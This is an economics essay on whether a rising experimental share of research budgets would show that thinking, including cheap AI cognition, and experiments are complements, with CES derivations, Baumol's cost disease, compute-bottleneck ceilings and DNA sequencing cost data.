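# Rising experimental costs as a sign that thinking and experiment are complements in research

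## What is the experimental share of a research budget, and why watch it?

The experimental share of a research budget is the fraction spent on experiments rather than on thinking. Thinking, or cognition, means choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, whether a person or an AI system does the work. Experimental costs are spending on what thinking alone cannot supply: instruments, materials, buildings, the running of clinical trials and, in AI research, the computing used for test runs. Economic theory suggests that if research needs both inputs and neither can easily replace the other, the experimental share should rise as AI makes thinking cheaper, because the experiments still have to be paid for. In the limit, they should take up nearly the whole budget.

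### One laboratory's accounts

*How much does it cost to run a laboratory in California?*, a guide from the industry body California Life Sciences, estimates that a mid-sized wet laboratory with 10 to 12 staff costs $2.1 million to $3.0 million or more a year. At the low end of each range, payroll is $900,000. The other $1.2 million covers the building (about $400,000), equipment and service contracts ($150,000), energy and water ($75,000), reagents and other costs. The guide's headline costs include no AI, so suppose the laboratory also buys $100,000 of AI services a year.

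| Item | Yearly cost | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | $900,000 | Cognition |
| AI services (supposed) | $100,000 | Cognition |
| Building, equipment, materials and other running costs | $1,200,000 | Experimental |
| Total | $2,200,000 | |

The experimental share is 1.2 divided by 2.2, or 55 percent. (The high end of the ranges gives 52 percent.) The same split can be expressed as share odds, which are experimental costs divided by cognition costs. The odds are 1.2 in this laboratory and 0.67 in one with a share of 40 percent. Odds are useful when the share is close to 100 percent, because a rise from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles them.

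The share depends a good deal on how the accounts are kept. Some of the payroll goes to technicians whose bench work is part of the experiment. If a third of the payroll is counted as experimental spending for that reason, the share rises to 68 percent. If the same laboratory is in a university that pays for the building, the share in the laboratory's own accounts is 44 percent on the original split. This second distortion is common. Simply Statistics' *Universities Do Spend Indirect Costs on Research, And It's Still Not Enough* (2025) explains that in biomedical research, grants cover salaries, supplies and equipment directly, while the institution carries large further expenses. Comparing the level of the share between two organisations is therefore risky, and following one set of accounts over time is safer.

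Few research budgets yet include a real charge for AI, and those that do are small. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports two campaigns to raise the yield of a chemical reaction, one directed by humans and one by an AI agent. The agent's campaign cost €202.58, including €98.00 for consumables and €100.79 for calls to the AI model, so the experimental share was about half. In the human campaign, consumables made up €229.56 of €232.51, or 99 percent, but only because the budget left out the chemists' hours. Neither budget includes equipment. The agent ran 23 experiments to the humans' 50, and its campaign was 13 percent cheaper. After spending €98 on consumables, however, the humans had reached a yield of 63.9 percent, compared with the agent's 58.8 percent.

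The experimental share looks very different in computational materials science. The AI-run project in *MatHarness* (2026) used about 970 hours of graphics-processor time on quantum-mechanical simulations, which serve as its experiments. The project kept no running total of its spending on AI thinking, but estimated from the price of single calls that it was at most a few tens of dollars. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per processor-hour, the experimental share would be about 98 percent.

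### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), determines whether cheaper thinking raises the experimental share. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. Two inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

A burger patty and its bun are complements. Suppose each costs a dollar, and then the price of buns drops to ten cents. People still buy one of each, so the patty's share of the bill rises from 50 percent to 91 percent even though its price stays the same. Butter and margarine, by contrast, are substitutes. When margarine gets cheaper, many households switch to it, and butter's share of spending on the two falls.

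Complements need not be used in proportions as fixed as the burger's. At an elasticity of 0.7, a laboratory that sees the price of thinking fall by 10 percent uses roughly 7 percent more thinking per experiment, so thinking still becomes a smaller share of its spending. At an elasticity of exactly one, the extra thinking offsets the lower price and the shares don't change. The price here is the effective price of cognition, meaning the quality-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of useful research thinking. A model that is cheap per attempt may not be cheap by this measure if it needs five attempts and a human check.

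### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that spending shifts toward whatever is hard to make cheaper is old. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it barely can. His extreme case was a half-hour horn quintet, which will always take two and a half hours of labour to perform. Wages in the two sectors have to move roughly together, or the musicians would leave. If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured good stays level, while the cost of the performance rises 2 percent a year indefinitely. Economists call this the cost disease.

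Rising cost shifts spending towards the slow sector only if people keep buying what it produces. In Baumol's analysis, if society holds the ratio of concerts to goods constant, the slow sector eventually employs nearly all workers. Starting from an even split, with the 2 percent gap, it employs about 88 percent of them after a century. If buyers instead keep their spending in fixed proportions, the number of concerts per manufactured good falls towards zero. Grand country houses and hand-made pottery declined in roughly this way.

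In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus checked the pattern against American industry data for 1948 to 2001. Stagnant sectors clearly had rising relative prices, which supports the cost half of the argument. Their relative real output fell, which means that buyers cut back somewhat, so the two findings together do not show how these sectors' share of spending changed.

Computing budgets offer a closer precedent. In 1985 Baumol, in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, pointed out that the price of hardware had collapsed. Estimates suggested that software and other labour-heavy work had grown from perhaps 20 percent of computing budgets to some 80 percent over the 1970s. Machines had become cheap while human thought remained expensive, and Baumol counted certain types of research among the "handicraft" activities that resist productivity growth. Research budgets may now shift in the same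 way with the roles reversed, as thinking becomes cheaper and experiments take up a larger share.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the cost disease to the economics of AI. In its model, output requires many complementary tasks, and machines take over a growing fraction of them. In one simulation, machines end up doing almost every task, yet their owners receive only about a third of income. The other two thirds goes to people doing the few remaining tasks, because the automated tasks have become so cheap.

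They then applied the same structure to the production of new ideas. Some research tasks run on capital and the rest on human researchers. With an elasticity below one, and with capital growing faster than the number of researchers, the output of ideas comes to depend only on the scarce input:

new ideas per year ∝ A^φ × C × S

A is the stock of existing ideas, φ measures how much past ideas help or hinder new ones, S is the number of researchers, and C rises as automation leaves them fewer tasks to cover. A single burst of automation therefore raises the output of ideas but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, as long as φ is below one. Growth speeds up permanently only if automation keeps reducing the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, the plentiful input can replace the scarce one, and growth explodes even without further automation.

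The scarce input in that model is people. Aghion and colleagues list carrying out experiments among the research tasks that automation has already helped. Their logic predicts a rising experimental share only if thinking becomes abundant and experiments replace people as the scarce input. The model does not show that this assumption is correct.

### What is at stake

If experiments are strong complements to thinking, a vast supply of AI researchers would speed up research much less than in proportion to their number. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies this for AI research, where the experimental input is computing. It weights thinking and computing equally in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, holds computing at today's level, and lets thinking grow without limit. For any σ below one, progress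 approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its present speed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress with computing fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1.00 | no ceiling |

Small differences in the elasticity have very large effects near the bottom of the table. The elasticity in the second row is close to 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that the research group Epoch AI had cited to warn that a shortage of computing could stall progress. For science more broadly, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, name experiments and clinical trials as stages that could reduce the gains from AI for a long time. They also cite Charles Jones, one of the two Joneses on the 2017 paper, who calculated that automating all cognitive labour without limit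 would raise the economy's output by only 50 percent if such labour accounts for about a third of output.

Forethought rejects the pessimistic reading in what it calls a rough research note. Better thinking can get more out of each experiment, because researchers can design sharper tests, run them at smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments. The usual estimates of the elasticity describe what happens when firms add more workers, whereas AI may supply smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the economic estimates don't cover the effect of smarter workers. Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to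 capital varied by a factor of about two, while the argument about AI requires extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude.

Its most interesting argument is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that scale, but progress in algorithms did not slow. This is evidence against the idea that such progress requires near-frontier experiments, though research staff and smaller experiments may have compensated.

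Laboratory science also gives the optimists some support. Agrawal and colleagues treat scientific productivity as the product of four stages, from asking questions to testing, so if the average design becomes twice as valuable, the same amount of testing produces twice as much. AI can also lower the price of experiments directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that once an automated laboratory runs thousands of reactions, the cost of reagents becomes the limiting factor, as we would expect if thinking and experiment are complements. Yet in this project the thinking went into reducing that cost, and the preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the AI and its robots cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 percent against the previous best.

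The two camps disagree less than they seem to, at least about AI research, where the dispute is over how strongly thinking and computing complement each other. Forethought's own best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which still makes the two weak complements.

### Why look at budgets

Nobody can measure the elasticity directly, and it may take years to learn whether cheap thinking makes discoveries come much faster. Changes in spending are visible sooner. Organisations already record spending for internal budgeting and tax, which is why Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, rate a spending share as highly feasible to track. Their measure is the share of AI research spending that goes on computing of all kinds. It combines experimental compute with research inference, the computing that runs AI systems as research workers, so it would rise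 even if all the new money went on inference. Calculating the experimental share requires separate figures for the two, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have asked AI companies to publish.

Budgets lag behind the technology, and Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures register automation only after it has happened. But even if the experimental share changes a year or two after cheap thinking arrives, it can still change well before that thinking produces results, especially in fields where a single trial takes most of a decade.

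A rising experimental share would be evidence that thinking and experiment are complements, but not proof, because more expensive instruments or a shift to questions that need more hardware would also raise it. It is also weak evidence unless the effective price of cognition has fallen over the same period. If that price drops steeply and the share stays flat or declines, with nothing else holding it down, the case for strong complements is much weaker.

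## Why would cheap thinking push the experimental share toward one?

In a standard economic model, a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of thinking and experiments that will do the job. The model predicts that cheap thinking will push the experimental share toward one, at a speed that depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### The production function

Let C be the quantity of useful thinking that a laboratory uses in a year, E the quantity of experiments, and R the amount of research it gets done. A CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution) links the three:

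R = [a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + b × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The positive weights a and b reflect how much each input matters in the field. As σ approaches zero, the laboratory needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like the burger patty and its bun. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, C^a × E^b with a + b = 1, and each input's share of spending stays constant.

The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles R. Because R measures research effort, this doesn't require discoveries to double too, which they rarely do. Cunningham and colleagues, who model AI research in this way, put any diminishing returns into a separate step that turns effort into discoveries. If good ideas become harder to find, discoveries will grow more slowly than the figures for R below.

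### From prices to share odds

The laboratory wants to reach a given R at the lowest total cost, p_C × C + p_E × E, where p_C is the effective price of cognition and p_E is the price of an experiment.

1. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on thinking adds exactly as much research as the last dollar spent on experiments. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money.
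2. One more unit of thinking adds a × (R/C)^(1/σ) to research, and one more experiment adds b × (R/E)^(1/σ). (These are the derivatives of the CES function.) Both amounts shrink as the laboratory uses more of the input in question.
3. Dividing each amount by its price and setting the two results equal makes R cancel out, which leaves the quantity of thinking per experiment: C/E = (a/b)^σ × (p_E/p_C)^σ.
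4. The share odds are (p_E × E)/(p_C × C). Substituting the result of step 3 gives:

share odds = (b/a)^σ × (p_E/p_C)^(1 − σ)

The term (b/a)^σ contains no prices, so it drops out when we compare the same laboratory at two dates. The odds then change only with the relative price, and the exponent 1 − σ determines how strongly they respond. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the same condition for AI companies, with computing in place of experiments, though its two estimates of σ conflict.

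When thinking becomes cheaper, the laboratory uses more of it per experiment by planning each test more carefully and analysing the results in more depth. If σ is below one, the laboratory spends less on this extra thinking than it saves from the lower price.

### A 100-fold fall in the price of thinking

If a laboratory has an experimental share of 40 percent, its odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the effective price of cognition then falls 100-fold while the price of experiments stays the same, the odds rise by a factor of 100^(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, this factor is 10, so the odds rise to 6.7 and the share rises to 6.7/7.7, or 87 percent.

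| σ | Thinking used per experiment | Spending on thinking per experiment | Experimental share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1 percent of before | 98.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | 10 percent of before | 87 percent |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 25 percent of before | 73 percent |
| 0.9 | 63 times | 63 percent of before | 51 percent |
| 1 | 100 times | unchanged | 40 percent |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times as much | 6 percent |

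As the price of thinking falls, the experimental share approaches one for any σ below one, but it moves very slowly when σ is near one. Halving the price would raise the share from 40 to 48.5 percent at σ = 0.5, but only to 41.7 percent at σ = 0.9, a change that a new building or a round of pay rises could easily hide. For the share to reach 90 percent, the price must fall about 180-fold at σ = 0.5, nearly 6,000-fold at 0.7 and some 200 billion-fold at 0.9, so in that last case no laboratory will get near the limit.

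For American research as a whole, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ between research labour and research capital at 0.7 to 0.8 by fitting a CES function to patent applications from 1968 to 2019. With those values, the 100-fold fall would raise the experimental share from 40 percent to between 63 and 73 percent, a large shift but still far from complete. However, they measured research capital as accumulated past R&D investment, less depreciation, which is not the same as instruments and materials. They also had no reliable data on how research income divides between labour and capital, and one of their two preferred versions assumes that capital receives a third.

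Computers are an example of an input that became cheap and lost share. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American private-sector income paid to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Businesses use far more computing, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown, as we would expect with an elasticity below one. But in the late 1990s the share had risen from about 3.7 percent to that 4.3 percent peak. So an input can gain share for some years as it gets cheaper, perhaps because people are still finding new uses for it.

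### What a cost share reveals

A budget also shows how much a little more thinking would raise output. Under cost minimisation and constant returns, an input's share of costs equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input, which is the percentage by which R rises when that input alone rises by one percent. This elasticity differs from σ, which compares two inputs with each other. Cunningham and colleagues prove the result for any number of inputs and any constant-returns function, CES or not.

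1. Let μ be the cost of getting one more unit of research done, and let M_C and M_E be the extra research from one more unit of thinking or of experiments. At the cheapest mix, p_C = μ × M_C and p_E = μ × M_E.
2. Multiplying by the quantities gives the spending on each input: μ × M_C × C on thinking and μ × M_E × E on experiments.
3. With constant returns, M_C × C + M_E × E = R. (This is Euler's theorem. One percent more of both inputs has to give one percent more research.) Total costs are therefore μ × R.
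4. Cognition's share of costs is μ × M_C × C divided by μ × R, or M_C × C/R. That is the elasticity of research to thinking.

In a laboratory with an experimental share of 40 percent, one percent more thinking therefore yields 0.6 percent more research. After the 100-fold fall in the price of thinking at σ = 0.5, thinking makes up only 13 percent of costs. One percent more thinking then yields 0.13 percent more research, while one percent more experiments yields 0.87 percent more. The laboratory still needs thinking, but it has so much that a little more hardly helps.

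*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equality to estimate how much AI thinking could speed up research. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of American R&D spending, so the paper sets the elasticity of research effort to cognitive labour at 0.7. It combines the inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, which keeps the elasticity at 0.7 however much thinking AI supplies. If the inputs are complements, the elasticity is 0.7 only for the first small additions of thinking and falls as more is added.

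Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the same point about all research machines, including AI. He puts their share of R&D spending at roughly a third, so making them one percent better speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. He also shows that this effect shrinks as the machines improve, so a calculation based on today's share overstates the gain from a large advance.

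### How much free thinking could add

At σ = 0.5 and a starting share of 40 percent, the CES function takes a simple form. Let c and e be the quantities of thinking and experiments as multiples of their starting levels, and R₀ the starting amount of research:

R/R₀ = 1/(0.6/c + 0.4/e)

When thinking is free, c grows without limit and the term 0.6/c vanishes. If the number of experiments stays the same (e = 1), research rises to 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its starting level. But the laboratory also no longer has to spend 60 percent of its budget on thinking. If it moves that money into experiments, it can run 2.5 times as many, and research rises to 6.25 times its starting level. Most of this gain comes well before thinking is free. With the budget fixed, the 100-fold price fall already raises research to 4.7 times its starting level.

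For a starting share s and any σ below one, the limit is s^(−σ/(1 − σ)) with the number of experiments fixed and s^(−1/(1 − σ)) with the whole budget moved into experiments. (The ceilings that Forethought calculated for AI research come from the fixed-experiments formula with s at one half.)

| σ | Limit with experiments fixed | Limit with the whole budget in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 2.5 times |
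| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 0.7 | 8.5 times | 21 times |
| 0.9 | about 3,800 times | about 9,500 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

One laboratory can shift its budget toward experiments without affecting their price. If every laboratory did this at the same time, suppliers of instruments, reagents and trial sites would probably raise their prices, and the gain for research as a whole would fall between the two columns.

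The starting experimental share matters as much as σ. At σ = 0.5, the limits are 10 and 100 times in a field where experiments take 10 percent of the budget, but 1.25 and about 1.6 times where they take 80 percent. Benjamin Jones similarly argues that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

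### Human and AI thinking

The analysis so far gives cognition a single price, but a laboratory buys thinking from both people and AI systems, which do different jobs. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If this human part is essential, cognition as a whole can remain expensive even when AI is cheap.

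A second CES function, this time for combining human and AI thinking, shows why. It implies the following price of cognition:

p_C = [h × p_H^(1 − τ) + m × p_M^(1 − τ)]^(1/(1 − τ))

Here p_H is the price of human thinking and p_M the price of AI thinking, both relative to their starting levels. Human and AI thinking start with shares h and m of spending on cognition, and τ (tau) is the elasticity of substitution between them. More capable AI enters the formula as a lower p_M, because a better system does the same work for less money. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which uses this kind of formula for work in general, treats capability the same way.

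If people account for 90 percent of spending on cognition, as in the California laboratory of the previous section, and τ is 0.5, then making AI completely free lowers p_C to 0.9², or 0.81. Cognition becomes only 19 percent cheaper because the laboratory still has to pay people for the part that AI can't do. If τ were above one, AI could replace people entirely, and free AI would drive p_C to zero.

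AI systems also take over tasks that people used to do, which affects the price far more. The table below divides the budget of the 40 percent laboratory into experiments, people and AI, with every elasticity set to 0.5. The rows after the first assume that AI is free and that all human tasks carry equal weight.

| Tasks done by AI | Experiments | People | AI | Research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
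| Today's AI tasks, at today's price | 40 percent | 54 percent | 6 percent | 1 |
| Today's AI tasks only | 43 percent | 57 percent | 0 | 1.1 times |
| Also half of today's human tasks | 60 percent | 40 percent | 0 | 2.2 times |
| Also nine tenths of them | 88 percent | 12 percent | 0 | 4.9 times |
| All thinking | 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 6.25 times |

People's share of the budget rises at first, from 54 to 57 percent, even though each unit of research needs less human labour. According to the derivation in *Execution and Evaluation*, better AI reduces human labour per unit of output at any elasticity, but reduces the human share of costs only when the elasticity is above one. The experimental share rises sharply only once AI takes over work that people now do.

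Cheap AI can also raise the human share of the budget while barely changing the experimental share. If people and AI are strong complements (τ = 0.5) and thinking and experiments are weak ones (σ = 0.9), making AI free raises the human share from 54 to 59.5 percent and the experimental share from 40 to only 40.5 percent. The experimental share could therefore stay flat in the first years of cheap AI even if thinking and experiments are complements.

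Real AI systems are not free, and their share of the budget could rise or fall. Aghion and colleagues describe how automating more tasks raises the share of spending that goes to automated work, while the falling price of that work lowers it. Computers' share of spending first rose and then fell, which fits this pattern.

People become the bottleneck if we group AI with other research machines. Benjamin Jones counts it together with microscopes, particle accelerators and every other research machine, and with an elasticity of 0.5 he finds that infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI handles only half of the machine tasks and the rest don't improve, the figure drops to 1.44. He calculates a limit of 225 if machines also take over 90 percent of human tasks, but this assumes infinitely good telescopes and accelerators as well as infinitely good AI. If experiments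 stay at their old price, as in the table, even automating all thinking gives only 6.25 times as much research per dollar.

### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation assumes that laboratories minimise costs, that they can buy as much of each input as they like at the market price, and that σ is constant.

Laboratories adjust their spending slowly, because employment contracts run for years and a funder may set the equipment budget before anyone knows what AI will cost. Managers can also misjudge what an extra researcher or machine would contribute. Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares are still informative in that case, because they reflect what the organisation believes each input adds.

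The assumption about prices is less restrictive than it sounds. Markets don't have to be fully competitive, because a laboratory responds to the price it pays even if a dominant supplier sets that price. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia's position makes the market for AI chips uncompetitive, which matters mainly because it makes prices harder to measure. The laboratory can also sell its results at a mark-up, because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, the mark-up cancels out when we compare one input with the other.

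The assumption that σ stays constant is the most doubtful one when the price of thinking falls 100-fold or more. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between single tasks at 0.3, but explain that the measured elasticity between labour and capital is higher because firms move tasks from people to machines when relative prices change. The estimates they cite for the wider economy range from 0.3 to 0.7. Forethought adds that long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. AI systems that think quickly might find such methods within weeks. Laboratories can also reach the same research goal by several routes, and will tend to choose the one that makes the best use of abundant thinking. If σ rises in this way, the experimental share could jump when thinking becomes cheap and later fall part of the way back.

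When experiments are rationed, the share no longer depends on σ. Committees allocate time on large telescopes, and a company may divide its computers among research teams by quota. Suppose the laboratory that spends 40 percent of its budget on experiments gets a fixed number of them at the old price. If it also has a fixed budget and spends all of it, the share stays at 40 percent, whatever σ is and however cheap thinking becomes, because the remaining 60 percent can only buy more thinking.

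If the laboratory can return money it doesn't need, the experimental share does rise, but less than it would if the laboratory could buy experiments freely. If σ = 0.5, the price of thinking falls 100-fold and each unit of research keeps the same value, the laboratory buys thinking until one more unit is worth only what it costs. Its experimental share is then 74 percent, compared with 87 percent if it could buy experiments freely. Under rationing, one more experiment would be worth about 5.5 times its price. If the accounts valued every experiment at that figure, experiments would make up 94 percent of costs. Much of the scarcity of experiments instead appears in waiting lists and rejected proposals, which budgets don't record.

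## What else can move the experimental share?

Suppose a laboratory's experimental share rises from 40 to 60 percent. Its share odds then rise 2.25-fold, from 0.67 to 1.5. In the formula above, that 2.25 equals the factor by which the relative price of experiments changed, raised to the power 1 − σ. The budget alone therefore provides one observation for two unknowns, the price change and σ.

If σ is 0.5, experiments must have become about 5 times more expensive relative to thinking. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is negative, so they must have become about 5 times cheaper. In the first case, the laboratory might have bought AI that does its analysis for a fraction of the old cost. In the second, it might have bought a cheap new instrument and let some of its theorists go, and its budget would look the same as in the first.

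Price data help narrow down σ, which equals 1 − ln(change in odds)/ln(change in relative price) as long as the weights in the production function stay fixed. The result depends heavily on how far the effective price of cognition has fallen. The table shows the σ implied by the same rise in the experimental share, from 40 to 60 percent, if the price of experiments doesn't change.

| Fall in the effective price of cognition | Implied σ |
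|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 0 |
| 3-fold | 0.26 |
| 5-fold | 0.50 |
| 100-fold | 0.82 |

A price fall of less than 2.25-fold could not explain the rise at any σ. Measurements of this price are likely to contain large errors because they have to account for improvements in quality. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) says that price indexes for AI services miss some of these improvements and so understate how fast AI is getting cheaper. A researcher who relied on such an index would overestimate how far σ is from one, and in this example would find thinking and experiment to be stronger complements than they are.

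### The identification problem

Even with perfect price data, we could not tell whether thinking and experiment are complements, because the weights a and b can change too. Economists call it biased technical change when new methods make one input more useful relative to the other. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that nobody can separate the elasticity from the bias using one economy's record of prices, inputs and output without further assumptions. For any such record, a production function with a different elasticity and a different bias fits equally well.

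Suppose we know that the laboratory's experiments have become 5 times more expensive relative to thinking, and that the odds in its budget have risen 2.25-fold.

| σ | Change in odds from prices alone | Change in b/a that explains the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | rise 3.1-fold | falls by about two thirds |
| 0.5 | rise 2.25-fold | almost none |
| 1 | none | rises 2.25-fold |
| 1.5 | fall by more than half | rises 2.9-fold |

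Every row fits the same prices and spending. Data on research output don't help choose between the rows, because multiplying both weights by the same factor changes output without changing the odds. (At σ = 1, where the weights have to add up to one, a general productivity term has the same effect.) Two estimates of σ for the same industry can therefore conflict, as Whitfill and Wu's do for AI companies, if they rest on different assumptions.

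Economists usually assume that the bias follows a smooth path, such as constant growth in the efficiency of each input. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested methods of this kind on simulated data with known true values. They found conditions under which economists can recover both the elasticity and the bias. The best approach is to estimate the production function jointly with the conditions for maximum profit, and to measure every variable relative to a baseline, such as its average over the period.

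Luoma and Luoto (2011) used the same simulation design in *A Critique of the System Estimation Approach of Normalized CES Production Functions*, but found that the standard way of estimating the joint system makes contradictory assumptions about its errors, which pulls the estimated σ towards one. Their method corrects this in simulations. But when σ is exactly one, the bias disappears from the equations, and they advise against using the system if the estimate is close to one. That is a serious limitation for AI research, where Forethought's best guess for σ was between about 0.83 and 1.

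The joint method also performed poorly on real data. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, applied it to Canada's business sector from 1961 to 2012, using accounts compiled by a single statistical agency. Several sets of values gave a locally best fit, and they could determine neither σ nor the biases from the data. Growiec and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for American research also comes from a national time series, so it needs similar caution.

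The assumption that technical progress follows a smooth path is particularly doubtful for AI, since a new model can make some kinds of thinking much cheaper within a day. *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2012) shows that the wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimated elasticity of substitution.

Another approach is to look for price differences unrelated to changes in technology. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from data on individual American factories at a point in time, so they needed no assumption about how technology evolves. The elasticity was about 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole and barely changed between 1972 and 2007. A similar study of research would compare similar laboratories that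 pay different prices for AI for reasons unrelated to their science, such as a subsidy in one country.

### Rising shares without cheap thinking

Some questions need more experiments than others. The Human Genome Project set out to produce one reference genome. Its successor, the International HapMap Project, looked for common genetic differences between people and had to sample more than 250 genomes to find them. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that fully sequencing them all might have cost more than $2.5 billion at the time. The researchers instead sequenced selected portions of the genome, then tested a larger number of people for the variants they had found. Designing the study this way replaced much of the sequencing, so thinking and experiments were to some degree substitutes even here.

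Moving to questions that need more experiment relative to thinking raises b/a in the production function. If prices don't change and σ is 0.5, b/a has to rise about fivefold to take the experimental share from 40 to 60 percent. Moving to harder questions that need proportionally more of both inputs doesn't change the share.

Regulation can raise the share directly by prescribing experiments. If a regulator doubles the number of patients in each trial, and both the cost per patient and spending on thinking stay the same, the odds double from 0.67 to 1.33 and the share rises from 40 to 57 percent. This happens whatever σ is, because the laboratory has no choice. Other rules lower the share. Safety assessments and ethics applications, for example, consist mostly of staff time. (A change in accounting categories can move the share in either direction without any change in the research.)

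The national experimental share can also change when funding shifts between fields, even if the share within each field stays the same. For example, suppose a country has two fields of research, one that spends 20 percent of its budget on experiments and one that spends 80 percent. If the second field receives a third of the money, the national share is 40 percent. If it receives two thirds, the national share is 60 percent.

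We can remove this effect by averaging the fields' shares with each field's weight fixed at its budget in one base year. However, some of the movement of money between fields may itself be a response to cheap thinking, because fields that rely heavily on thinking become cheaper to fund. Oberfield and Raval derived a formula for the same problem among factories, and it carries over to fields:

σ_total = (1 − χ) × σ + χ × ε

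Here σ is the elasticity within each field, and ε measures how strongly funders shift research towards fields that become relatively cheaper. The number χ (chi) runs from zero, when all fields have the same experimental share, to one, when each field uses only one input. In the two-field country with a national share of 40 percent, χ is one third. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, σ_total is exactly 1. A small fall in the price of thinking then raises the experimental share in both fields, but the national share doesn't change because funders shift money to the field that relies more on thinking.

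The gap was smaller among American factories. Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of roughly one half within the average plant in 1987, compared with 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Still, a national total can stay flat even if thinking and experiment are strong complements in every laboratory. Totals for AI have a further weakness. A few companies make most of the investment in frontier models, so industry-wide figures mainly reflect how those companies behave, as Bontadini and colleagues point out.

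### What can hide complementarity

Experiments can get cheaper too, and DNA sequencing is an extreme example. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
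| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

The total fall is about 180,000-fold. More than half of it, in proportional terms, came before 2010, including a 100-fold fall in the two years after October 2007, when the centres switched to a second generation of sequencing machines. Prices have kept falling since the series ended. Illumina (2025), which makes sequencing machines, puts the current price at around $200.

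These figures are a reasonable guide to the price of an experiment. They cover the staff, reagents and machines needed to produce the data, along with initial processing, but leave out most of the thinking, such as interpreting the results and developing better methods. However, the figures from 2008 onwards assume that researchers already have a reference genome, which makes the task easier.

If a laboratory's experiments consisted entirely of sequencing, and thinking, like sequencing, had become 100 times cheaper between 2007 and 2009, the relative price of the two would not have changed. The experimental share would have stayed flat at any σ, so it would have provided no evidence of complementarity. If the price of thinking had stayed the same and σ were 0.5, the share would have dropped from 40 percent to about 6 percent.

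In *The real cost of sequencing*, Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) wrote that new approaches to storing and analysing data were becoming more important as sequencing got cheaper and data accumulated. Complementarity predicts a shift in this direction, although these approaches could become more important without taking a larger share of spending.

But cheaper sequencing also led researchers to ask questions that need more of it. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) describes how lower prices allow larger population studies and deeper sequencing to find rare variants. One customer of the sequencing-machine maker Ultima Genomics now runs more than 100,000 whole-genome samples a month. In the production function, the fall in the price of experiments also raised b/a. An estimate that ignored this link would put σ too high, because the new questions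 keep the experimental share from falling as far as it would from the lower price alone. AI could create a similar problem by making experiments and thinking cheaper at the same time, as in OpenAI's protein project.

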